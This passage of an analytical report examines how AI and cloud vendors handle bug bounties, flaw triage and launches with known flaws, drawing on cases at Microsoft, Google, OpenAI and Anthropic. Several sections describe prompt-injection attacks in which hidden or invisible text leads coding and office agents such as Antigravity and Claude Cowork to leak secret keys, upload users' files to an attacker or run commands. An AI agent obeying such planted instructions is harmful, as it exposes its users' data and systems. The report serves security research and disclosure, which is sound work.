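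The own-session argument also assumes that the user wants the output and can bear the consequences, which is not true when, for example, a suicidal person gets a chatbot to discuss methods. Microsoft does accept reports about self-harm content, hate speech and other harmful output. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents involving the vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it may overstate the share of harms that attract attention. Many of these incidents also involve no attacker and are not security flaws.

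When a business deploys a chatbot, an attack can also harm that business. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's assistant to issue an undeserved refund. The customer has stayed in their own session, but the shop has lost money. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* usually doesn't pay for injections that affect only the attacker. That rule suits a consumer chatbot, which has no separate deployer to harm, but a vendor that applied it to business customers would miss losses like the shop's.

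The claim that the output is available elsewhere has become weaker in at least one case. In 2023, Google gave finding a flaw in open-source software as an example of something harmless because other tools could already do it. By 2026, according to Keverenge, Google's own AI agents were finding flaws that had gone unnoticed in code for years. An attacker gains a great deal if a task that once took an expert a month now takes an afternoon, even if the task was always possible.

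Microsoft uses a better test for malicious uses of AI, asking whether the model significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources that a harmful act requires. It gives particular weight to information that is not widely available. The answer can change with every new model, so a company that once ranked a kind of jailbreak as harmless has to reassess it.

The claim that time is limited deserves more suspicion than the other points. Analysts cannot read every report, but the company decides how many analysts to hire. If it hires too few in order to spend the money on new features, serious flaws will wait behind minor ones, and its managers can truthfully say that the security team is ranking flaws as well as it can. Commercial pressure and sensible triage would then both explain the delay. Readers cannot tell the two apart from the published rules, because the rules do not include staffing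 or the length of the queue.

### Who decides what counts as harm

The company that would have to make the repair usually decides whether a flaw matters. Microsoft and Anthropic both reserve this decision to their "sole discretion". Companies know things outsiders don't, such as how many customers use a feature and whether another defence would stop an attack. But they also save money when they decide that a flaw has no impact. Some disputes become public, as when Google refused to act on a report about hidden text in Gemini.

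OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This spares analysts the hundred fruitless attempts that Brown and Jaycox worry about, but success rate is a poor measure of harm. An attack that works 5% of the time would miss the threshold, yet if an attacker sent it to 10,000 people whose assistants read it, about 500 would become victims.

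OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, and the company may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm. But these flaws must also have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A flaw that could do serious harm might therefore not qualify if it has no clear fix, even though the lack of a fix makes it more worrying.

Companies also exclude flaws they already know about. Microsoft typically does not pay for reports of flaw patterns if it is "actively investigating broad mitigations" for them. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a general fix for ways of bypassing the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding tool, and warned researchers that it would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. Google lists known issues for its coding tool Antigravity.

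There are good reasons for this. A company gains little by paying twice for the same information, and one general repair may be better than twenty small ones. But neither Microsoft nor Anthropic sets a deadline for the general repair. In the meantime, researchers have less reason to look for variants, some of which might have shown that the problem was worse than the company thought.

Some rules shift responsibility to the user. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, not a flaw in Claude Code. That is fair to programmers who understand the risk, but less fair to those who don't. The rule also suits Anthropic, much as blaming customers for disputed withdrawals suited British banks in Anderson's comparison.

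The vendor's judgement also affects which flaws enter the public CVE catalogue. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it would assign CVE numbers only to exploitable and important security issues, not to jailbreaks, and generally not to flaws on its own servers. The last exclusion seems to conflict with the CVE Program's rule against refusing a number merely because a product runs in the cloud.

### Rules and prices at four companies

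The four companies agree more about ordinary jailbreaks than about anything else:

| Company | Prompt injection | Ordinary jailbreaks | Jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted if it hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time | Excluded | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biology, in a private programme |
| Google | Accepted if it harms a victim's account or affects decisions about victims | Excluded | No fixed price; in 2024 it planned grants for selected researchers |
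| Microsoft | Paid if it has a security impact on someone other than the attacker | Reports accepted as content issues, typically without payment | Reports accepted, typically without payment |
| Anthropic | No separate rule; accepts flaws in its code, such as ways around permission prompts | Excluded from the bounty, but researchers may report them by email | Up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological threats |

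Rewards for ordinary security flaws have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced that the company was raising its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026, OpenAI more than quadrupled the average midpoint of its rewards for medium, high and critical flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Exceptional ones can still earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

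OpenAI's safety programme started much lower, offering up to $7,500 for flaws in agents when it launched in March, according to the journalist Quinn. Microsoft has a similar gap in its rewards for critical flaws in consumer Copilot. It pays up to $30,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker inject program code, but only up to $8,000 for inference manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection. This gap may not mean that Microsoft places a low value on AI flaws, because it also pays at most $8,000 for cross-site scripting, a common website flaw, and a prompt injection that qualifies in several categories earns the highest of their rewards. A bounty has to attract researchers, so its size depends on how hard a flaw is to find as well as how much harm it could do.

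The biology rewards are harder to explain by commercial self-interest alone. OpenAI offers more for a universal jailbreak on biology than its standard maximum for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, although a pathogen would mostly harm people who are not its customers. A disaster would also hurt OpenAI, and a company might want to show regulators that it takes the risk seriously. Still, these rewards are evidence that companies will pay to find flaws that would mainly hurt strangers, at least when the possible harm is catastrophic.

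In February 2025 Microsoft began to pay up to $5,000 for moderate flaws in consumer Copilot. The trade publication eWeek quotes the company's explanation that even moderate flaws can have significant effects. Microsoft also adopted the severity scale it uses for other online services, according to its *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025). But it pays nothing for moderate inference manipulation in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that works with a business's mail and documents. Its explanation for the consumer product would seem to apply at least as well to the business one, where the stakes are higher.

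OpenAI and Anthropic also treat new products differently. OpenAI plans short campaigns that pay researchers extra to test newly launched features. Anthropic classes products in preview or beta as "non-core" for a month after release, which presumably means lower rewards. Anthropic may expect to find many of the early flaws itself and not want to pay outsiders for them. But if customers are already using the product, outside help could be most valuable in that first month.

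### From policy to repair

A company's policy on which flaws researchers should report does not always show customers which ones it will fix. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did not mention AI flaws in the policy that Piao and colleagues studied, but it had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. A company can also accept a report and pay for it, then put off fixing the flaw.

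Companies are more willing to promise a quick reply to a report than a quick fix. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a service commitment, typically a time limit for responding, compared with 31% of policies that didn't. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, and Anthropic promises to do so. Neither commits to a deadline for fixing flaws, and Anthropic promises to address them only "to the extent feasible". A fixed deadline would be hard to meet for prompt injection but much easier for ordinary coding errors.

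Google has published a rare figure on how it handled reports of AI flaws. In the first year of its AI programme it received more than 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six, or roughly 23, led a product team to mitigate the problem. Brown and Jaycox say the rate was similar across Google's wider reward programme, which suggests that its product teams were no more likely to dismiss AI reports than others. Many of the remaining reports were probably invalid or out of scope, so they aren't necessarily neglected flaws, and a mitigation may not fully fix the problem. Google had paid more than $50,000 for AI reports by then. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* puts the total above $430,000 by October 2025, when Google launched a dedicated AI programme. The increase shows growing interest from researchers and more spending by Google, but not how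 many flaws it fixed.

Companies sometimes respond to a flaw with a warning instead of a repair. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. It also paid Aonan Guan $100 for reporting the severe flaw in its coding tool, though it may have chosen that amount for another reason. A warning is cheap and can be useful, but it leaves the customer to deal with the risk.

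The public knows least about the most dangerous jailbreaks. Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes must sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's participants need its consent to publish even a resolved jailbreak. This secrecy makes sense because a published method might help someone build a weapon, but it also means that outsiders cannot find out how long a jailbreak keeps working after the company has paid for it.

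## What insiders and official inquiries report

People who worked at a company can sometimes explain why it left a particular flaw open, which its published rules cannot do. The best-documented case concerns Microsoft's login and email services, which are cloud software, not AI. It is relevant because Microsoft sells its business AI products through the same cloud, and the Microsoft Security Response Center handles reports of security flaws in both.

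### A login flaw at Microsoft

In 2016 Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, was investigating a break-in at a large technology company. He told ProPublica in 2024 that after months of research he had found a serious flaw in a Microsoft product that millions of people used to log on at work. The flaw let an intruder who had already broken into a customer's own servers pose as any employee in the cloud and leave almost no trace.

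The response center declined to act. Its staff argued that an attacker would first have to get into a server on the customer's premises, and that the "security boundary" was there, not at the later step into the cloud. Former employees said the term had no formal definition at the time.

Harris then went to the team that managed the product. He accepted that a lasting repair would take time, but wanted Microsoft to tell customers to switch off single sign-on, a convenient feature, in the meantime. By his account, a product manager objected mainly that a public warning would alert attackers and that the workaround could alienate the federal government, whose employees had to log on with smart cards that would no longer get them into the cloud. Harris recalled the manager calling the matter "a business decision, not a technical one". He said the manager also feared that Microsoft would be less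 likely to win a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract, and that the team did not want to lose an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to sign in twice.

The security company CyberArk published the flaw in 2017, and researchers at Mandiant demonstrated an attack in March 2019. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, the SolarWinds attack became public. Russian hackers had used the flaw to steal data from several federal agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the feature, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. It began offering a long-term alternative in 2022.

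Switching off the feature would have had drawbacks for customers, so Microsoft may have been right not to recommend it to everyone. Its silence is harder to defend, because a private or public warning would have let each customer decide. The New York Police Department switched the feature off after Harris explained the risk to one of its officials. Fear of alerting attackers was a reasonable ground for secrecy only until CyberArk published its post, and Microsoft made no public comment on the post at the time.

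Microsoft defends its ranking of the flaw as honest. It told ProPublica that its assessment "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". CyberArk's experience partly supports this. Before publishing, CyberArk described the flaw to a private group of about ten security researchers from various firms, and the others in the group were dismissive. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told Congress that the attackers had used the technique in only 15%, or nine, of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified. The flaw could also be expected to rank low because attackers must already have broken in to use it.

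But Harris says everyone on the product team agreed it was "a huge issue" and still did not want to move quickly. If so, the team did not think the stakes were low. This is the most important claim in the story, and it rests mainly on Harris's memory of one conversation. Three former colleagues remember him complaining about the team at the time, though they had heard about its refusal from him. Microsoft did not dispute his account. Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, and he admits his ego was bruised when CyberArk got the credit for the discovery.

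Other former employees described the incentives behind such decisions. Product managers' pay depended on releasing new features that brought in revenue. Nate Warfield, who worked at the response center for four years from 2016, said that fixing "a bunch of security bugs" would not earn anyone a promotion. The center received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and never had enough staff. Dustin Childs, who worked there earlier, said that analysts learned from this to look for ways to reach a "won't fix" decision. Decisions that looked careless to researchers may therefore have resulted from a limited staffing budget.

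### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The most thorough official account of Microsoft's priorities is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The review covers an attack in which hackers linked to China got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Board, whose members come from government and industry, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's full cooperation.

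The hackers had a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they were legitimate users. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage and did not prioritize building an automatic system. If it had kept replacing keys by hand, the stolen key would have been useless by 2023. Other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked, so remedies were available. The Board concluded that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management".

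Microsoft knew that it had stopped replacing keys, but the attack also needed a coding error that let a key for consumer accounts open business accounts. The Board did not find that Microsoft had known about the error. It also did not identify a manager who chose revenue over security. The timing suggests that Microsoft stopped replacing keys because it feared another outage. Customers notice an outage immediately, whereas an old key does no harm until somebody steals it. Fear of an outage is a kind of commercial pressure, but it differs from the race to release features that Warfield described.

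The link to revenue is clearer in how Microsoft sold its security logs. The State Department discovered the attack through detailed records of access to its mail, which Microsoft provided only with more expensive licences. The Board said cloud providers should stop charging extra for such logs. ProPublica found that after SolarWinds, Microsoft developed an efficient way to detect attacks on the login flaw but offered it only in a paid product. A vendor that bears little of its customers' losses has even less reason to prevent attacks if it can sell those customers tools to detect them.

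The Board's account also gives reason to be careful about companies' own explanations. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable cause for the theft of the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for part of this explanation, but left the post uncorrected until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material", but the Board disagreed because customers needed to know that attackers might still be able to get in the same way.

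### What Microsoft changed

*Prioritizing security above all else* (Nadella, 2024) told Microsoft's employees to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant putting it ahead of new features. Bill Gates had given staff almost the same instruction in 2002, and the Board concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it. A memo from the chief executive is therefore weak evidence of lasting change.

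Money and staff are better evidence. In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, written testimony to a House committee, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. Microsoft had added 1,600 security engineers that fiscal year and planned to add 800 more security positions in the next. It would also base part of its senior executives' pay on progress in security, which addresses the complaint that only new features were rewarded. Smith's admission is valuable because it went against the company's interest, though Microsoft could hardly have defied the Board while selling to the government. The Record reported that Smith also faced questions at the hearing about who sat on the Board.

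The Board had suggested that Microsoft give new features lower priority until it had substantially improved security. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* objected that Microsoft was still developing its core products, which it had stopped doing during its security drive two decades earlier, and was in a "mad rush to spread AI everywhere". Thurrott still thought the company was sincere. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), by April 2025 the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the security work for 11 months.

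According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. These are the company's own assessments, and they do not show whether it now fixes reported flaws faster.

In March 2026, ProPublica described how FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, had assessed a Microsoft product for sensitive government data. In 2024, FedRAMP's reviewers could examine only two of the product's many services, but they found fundamental issues, including with the "timely remediation of vulnerabilities". They had little confidence in their ability to judge its overall security. FedRAMP authorised the product anyway in December 2024, largely because agencies already depended on it. Microsoft said it had never received this feedback and had since met FedRAMP's conditions.

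The reviewers' summary does not list flaws or repair times, so it cannot show that Microsoft neglected any particular flaw. It does show that a large customer may have little leverage once it has adopted a product. The Justice Department had deployed the product in 2020, long before FedRAMP finished its review, and a department official said that Microsoft's representative urged the department to "throw around our weight" to obtain the authorisation. People familiar with Microsoft's systems told ProPublica that the trouble arose because the company had built its cloud services partly on decades-old code, which its own engineers struggled to map.

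In July 2026 Microsoft was overhauling its security business around AI and had cut several hundred jobs, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft is rebuilding its security business around AI, and cutting hundreds*. The overhaul concerns the security products Microsoft sells, not the engineers who protect its own systems, so the cuts do not show a retreat from the reforms.

### Hurried testing at OpenAI

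Insiders at AI companies have complained mostly about research and testing before release, not about the handling of reported flaws. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next models. He listed security and adversarial robustness (a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave) among the neglected subjects.

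Adversarial robustness covers both jailbreaks and prompt injection, so Leike's complaint is relevant to chatbot flaws. If OpenAI gave too little computing power to that research, it may have fewer defences today than it could have had, and the lack of a complete remedy would be partly the result of its own choices. But Leike was writing about priorities for future models, and he did not identify a flaw that OpenAI knew about and left unfixed.

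OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They were not sure when they would reach their safety standard, and said "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Such a promise is easy to make, but OpenAI did shelve one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests.

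Fortune (2024) named eight other safety researchers who left, including the cofounder John Schulman. The departures suggest discontent, but people leave for many reasons, and a resignation alone is weak evidence of how a company handles security reports.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while some testers of later models had less than a week. One current tester called the change "reckless". OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

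That answer is partly plausible. A computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight, and a small update needs less testing than a new model. But automated tests mostly check for problems somebody has already thought of. An outside expert who gets only three days with a model is much less likely to find a new problem.

Windows Central wrote that the report seemingly corroborated Leike's complaint. The report supports the claim that OpenAI was in a hurry, but it is not evidence that the company neglects known flaws. Cutting tests can make a company look better at patching, because it finds fewer flaws to fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six months of testing would find 50 flaws in a model and one week would find five. A company that tests for a week and repairs all five has fixed every flaw it knows about, but it releases the model with 45 others. If it tested for six months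 and repaired 40, it would leave ten known flaws unfixed but release a safer model.

Much of this testing also does not concern security flaws as defined here. Some of it measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a danger that would exist even if every user were authorised and nobody broke a security rule. Commercial pressure could easily lead the same company to shorten tests and delay fixes to security flaws, but evidence of shortened tests is only indirect evidence of delayed fixes.

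### What Anthropic told investors

Companies selling shares to the public in the United States must describe their business risks, and investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 is therefore a different kind of insider account from a resignation letter. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing.

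The length of the risk list is weak evidence of either danger or candour, because listing a risk protects a company from investors who might later complain that they weren't warned. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic had tried to sound like a normal business by playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic's statements about competition are more useful. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company says that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will not unilaterally slow the development of leading models. Anthropic was presenting a business plan to potential shareholders, so it had reason to stress speed. Still, a company known for its concern with safety was describing a race that it does not think it can leave. A manager there would feel pressure to postpone a repair that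 delayed a launch. This general account of business risks does not show whether any manager at Anthropic has done so.

### Who speaks, and what they have to gain

Employees who think their company handles security well seldom call a reporter. Even a well-run response team will produce some damning stories if it handles enough reports. A team that receives 500 reports a month and wrongly dismisses one in a hundred will make 60 bad decisions a year, any of which could lead to another attack like SolarWinds. Harris's case is therefore good evidence that business reasons can delay action on a serious flaw, but poor evidence of how often they do. Warfield's account of promotions is less open to this objection because it concerns an incentive that many employees faced rather than a single decision.

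Witnesses on both sides have had commercial interests. Nick DiCola, who used to be Harris's boss and blamed the pressure to win the cloud market, now works for a security company. Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department official who authorised the government cloud product and criticised FedRAMP's review of it, took a job at Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft said there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and those decisions.

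Court cases could provide better evidence, since prosecutors can demand internal documents. In late 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of Accenture, a consulting company. ProPublica reports that prosecutors accuse her of hiding a cloud platform's security deficiencies from assessors to help the company win and keep federal contracts. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government itself.

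## Launches with known flaws and launches held back

A manager who approves a launch has to weigh the schedule against known flaws, so launch decisions are a more direct test of commercial pressure than resignation letters or risk filings. Google and Anthropic released AI agents with weaknesses that a researcher had already reported, while Microsoft and OpenAI have held products back.

### Google's Antigravity

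On 18 November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a code editor whose AI agents can write code, run commands and use a browser. Google built it on the code of another editor, Windsurf, which it had licensed a few months earlier for about $2.4 billion. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had reported flaws to Windsurf in May and written about them in August in a series on AI coding tools.

Rehberger tested Antigravity for the same flaws during its first week. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes five weaknesses, including two data leaks that he had already found in Windsurf. An attacker who got the agent to read hidden instructions could steal a programmer's secret keys or run commands on the programmer's computer. The agent also followed instructions written in invisible text, a weakness of Google's models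 that Rehberger says he first reported when the company's chatbot was still called Bard.

Windsurf had known about some of the flaws for six months, and Google had known about the invisible text for longer. It is less clear what the people who approved the launch knew. Rehberger wrote that, as an outsider, he could not tell why the flaws were still there, but he guessed that Google's security team "was caught a bit off guard by Antigravity shipping". Google began to publish a list of known issues only after researchers had started sending in reports, which gives his guess some support. If Rehberger is right, poor organisation explains the launch better than greed does. But a company in less of a hurry would probably have given its security team time to look at the product. Google launched Antigravity with its new model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the model's schedule may have set the date for both.

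Google's handling of an early report also suggests confusion. The security company Mindgard found that a malicious project could plant code that ran whenever Antigravity started, even after the user reinstalled it. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), the company reported this on 19 November, and two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" because it already knew about the issue. Mindgard objected that the flaw was not on Google's list of known issues, and Google reopened the report the same day. On that list, Google invited reports of attacks that worked with automatic commands switched off, as this one did. On 25 November Google widened the wording of one known issue without telling Mindgard, and Mindgard published its findings. Google then passed the report to the product team, which would decide whether to fix the flaw.

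Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it had an interest in making the episode look bad. Even so, the sequence of events looks more like analysts working from a new and incomplete list than a considered decision to accept the risk.

By the end of Antigravity's first week, Google had publicly listed two known issues: prompt injection could make the agent leak data or run commands. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, noted that Google said it was working on fixes and that researchers could no longer earn a bounty for reporting these issues. Google therefore knew about the flaws while it continued to offer the product, with recommended settings that let the agent decide when to ask for permission.

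Those settings had commercial value because Antigravity lets a programmer run several agents at once and check on them occasionally, and frequent requests for approval would make this feature much less attractive. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, the report by the security company PromptArmor that Willison was commenting on, calls it "extremely implausible" that users would review every action. PromptArmor did not report its findings to Google because Google had said it already knew of such risks.

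Rehberger wanted Google to require human approval by default for actions with serious consequences. Approval is a weaker protection than it sounds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its Claude Code coding tool approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests increased. Google was not obviously wrong to avoid constant approval requests. Strictly limiting the files and websites an agent could reach would have interrupted users less and protected them better.

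Google had a list of websites that Antigravity's browser could visit without the user's approval. PromptArmor found that the default list included a site where anyone can set up a page and record the data sent to it. Google could have removed that entry with almost no effort and without solving prompt injection. Its failure to do so is better evidence of haste or carelessness than the absence of approval requests.

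Google showed users a notice about the risk of data leaks when they first opened Antigravity. It also asked whether they trusted the files in a project and warned that an agent might take unsafe actions that led to "data exfiltration or data loss". But Mindgard found that the agent, the product's main feature, never finished loading if the user answered no. The notice did not mention that an attacker might run code on the user's computer.

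It is hard to establish when Google fixed the flaws on its original list. Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* reports that the company promised public updates as it released fixes. Google later offered a secure mode that ran commands in an isolated environment and restricted network access. Pillar Security found a way around it and told Google on 6 January 2026. Google patched that flaw on 28 February, 53 days later, and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*. By then Google was evidently willing to treat a prompt injection attack as a security flaw that needed fixing, but the date of this patch does not show when it fixed the flaws from Windsurf, or whether it did.

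### Anthropic's Claude Cowork

In September 2025 Anthropic released a feature that lets its chatbot Claude create files and run code. The company warned on its support pages that the feature "may put your data at risk" (Edwards, 2025, *Claude’s new AI file creation feature ships with deep security risks*). Claude ran the code on an isolated machine that could contact only a short list of approved websites. One of them was Anthropic's service for developers, which accepts file uploads from anyone with an account.

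Rehberger found that an attacker could use prompt injection to make Claude upload a victim's data to the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* says that he reported this to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, and that the company closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue, which its bug bounty did not cover. On 30 October Anthropic said that the bounty did cover such leaks and blamed a "process hiccup".

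Rehberger had also suggested a fix: letting the isolated machine communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This would close this route for stolen data, though it would not stop prompt injection. By the end of October, Anthropic therefore knew of the flaw and of a plausible way to limit it.

On 12 January 2026, eleven weeks after the report, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that could read, edit and create files in a folder on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same route was open in Cowork. In the demonstration, Cowork sent a loan document containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers to an attacker's account without asking the user for approval.

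Anthropic reacted quickly in public. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that the company planned to update Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated environment where it ran code. On the same day, Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Willison noted. Until then, only subscribers paying $100 or $200 could use it. That decision is hard to reconcile with concern about a serious flaw, unless Anthropic thought attacks were very unlikely or expected to fix the flaw within days.

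The date of the repair is uncertain. Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a personal blog post, puts a partial fix in mid-February but gets other dates wrong. Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude, which Willison (2026) dates to late May, describes a completed repair. If the blog is right, the route stayed open for about 16 weeks after Rehberger's report; at most, it stayed open for seven months. The repair closely resembles Rehberger's suggestion, since Cowork can now contact Anthropic's service only with a credential issued for that session.

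In the same account, Anthropic lists the flaw among risks that "we missed". It says its engineers had thought of the approved list as a filter on destinations, but approving a website also gives an agent access to every function available there. This plausibly explains the original mistake, but not why Anthropic launched Cowork with the flaw. By then Rehberger had reported it, Anthropic had accepted that it was in scope, and the details were public. Anthropic mentions an outside report in its description of the flaw, but not the one from October.

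One plausible reason for the delay is that the team that built Cowork did not know about the report, which Anthropic had initially sorted into the wrong category. The repair may also have been harder than it looks. Anthropic says its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer, so the check had to run inside the virtual machine.

Or Anthropic may have been in too much of a hurry. It had said that Claude Code wrote all of Cowork in a week and a half. In *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, The Decoder asks whether security got enough attention in that time. If Anthropic could build a product that fast, it could probably have added one more check in the eleven weeks before the launch, had somebody made it a priority.

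Anthropic could argue that the stakes were low. The attack required a user to give Cowork a malicious file, PromptArmor's demonstration was not a real theft, and the first version had a limited number of paying users. When it launched Cowork, Anthropic also had about eleven days left of the 90 customarily allowed for fixing a flaw. But that custom doesn't justify putting the same flaw into a new product, where it can do more damage.

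The defaults in the earlier Claude feature show that Anthropic did weigh the risk for different customers. Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude convinced to exfiltrate private data* reports that network access was on by default for individual subscribers and off for businesses on the Team and Enterprise plans. This difference fits the idea that vendors take better care of customers who could cancel large contracts, but it also has an innocent explanation. A business usually has an administrator who can decide whether the benefit is worth the risk, and most individuals do not.

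### Preview labels and warnings

Anthropic called Cowork a "research preview" with "unique risks due to its agentic nature and internet access". This kind of label lets a company release a product while declaring it unfinished. Doing so can be reasonable, because some flaws in an agent appear only when people use it for real work, and a trial with a few thousand volunteers puts fewer people at risk than a general release. If the volunteers understand the danger and risk only their own data, they can decide for themselves whether an early version is worth it.

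Cowork's users were not well placed to make that decision. Anthropic advised them to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*. Willison thought it unfair to ask this of non-programmers. Anthropic's engineers seem to agree. They write that they gave Cowork a stronger barrier than Claude Code because office workers should not have to judge technical commands.

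Even experts miss attacks of this kind. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic used a friendly email to persuade a colleague to give Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent secret keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The colleague did not notice anything wrong, and an estate agent reading a client's documents is unlikely to do better. A warning can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws to Anthropic in which Claude Code ran an attacker's code before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for the user's answer.

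Anthropic also told Cowork's users not to give it access to sensitive files. But PromptArmor pointed out that the company gave this warning while encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many people keep such files. A user who followed the warning would lose much of the benefit Anthropic advertised.

The "research preview" label is weakest as a defence when the user is not the person at risk. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the stolen document contained a borrower's finances. A borrower in that position would not have seen the label, let alone agreed to the risk. The warning does little to reduce the harm to the borrower, but in the economic model it might reduce the share of the harm that Anthropic bears, because customers have less reason to complain about a danger they accepted.

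A useful warning would describe the specific flaw and a way to avoid it. Anthropic's documentation for the earlier Claude feature came fairly close. It said that an attacker could trick Claude into sending data to outsiders, and users could switch off network access. But the default setting was called "Package managers only", after the services that programmers use to download software. Rehberger thought that users might assume this setting was safe, because the name doesn't indicate that Claude could also upload their files to a stranger's account.

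The number of people who can use a preview also matters, as does what would end it. Anthropic gave more people access to Cowork within four days, before it had fixed the flaw. Microsoft had done the opposite with its Recall product.

### Microsoft's Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that takes frequent pictures of the computer's screen so that the user can later search for something they saw. It runs on the user's computer, not in the cloud. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella had told employees to put security ahead of new features, and planned to ship a preview on new laptops on 18 June.

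Outside researchers obtained early versions and found that Recall stored the text from its screenshots in a database that any program running under the user's account could read. Malicious software could have stolen months of a user's messages, including some the user had deleted. On 7 June Microsoft said that it would turn Recall off by default, encrypt the database and require users to prove their identity. Six days later it withdrew Recall from the June launch and said it would offer the feature first to volunteers in its Windows testing programme. They received it in November 2024, and Microsoft began the general release in April 2025, about ten months late.

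Recall is the clearest case of a company missing a launch date to fix a security flaw. Microsoft's engineers knew the remedies well, and they were ordinary ones, so no technical limit forced the original design. Microsoft acted only after public criticism, and it postponed the launch on the day Smith had to answer questions in Congress about the company's security. The delay is therefore as consistent with a response to bad publicity as with concern for users. But a company with no interest in security could have kept to its launch date after announcing the changes on 7 June.

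### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI has held back several releases even though no flaw had been publicly exposed in this way. In July 2025 it postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman's reason, that once the weights (the numbers that make up the model) are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI could not fix copies on other people's computers, so releasing first and repairing later lost much of its usual advantage. It released the model in August.

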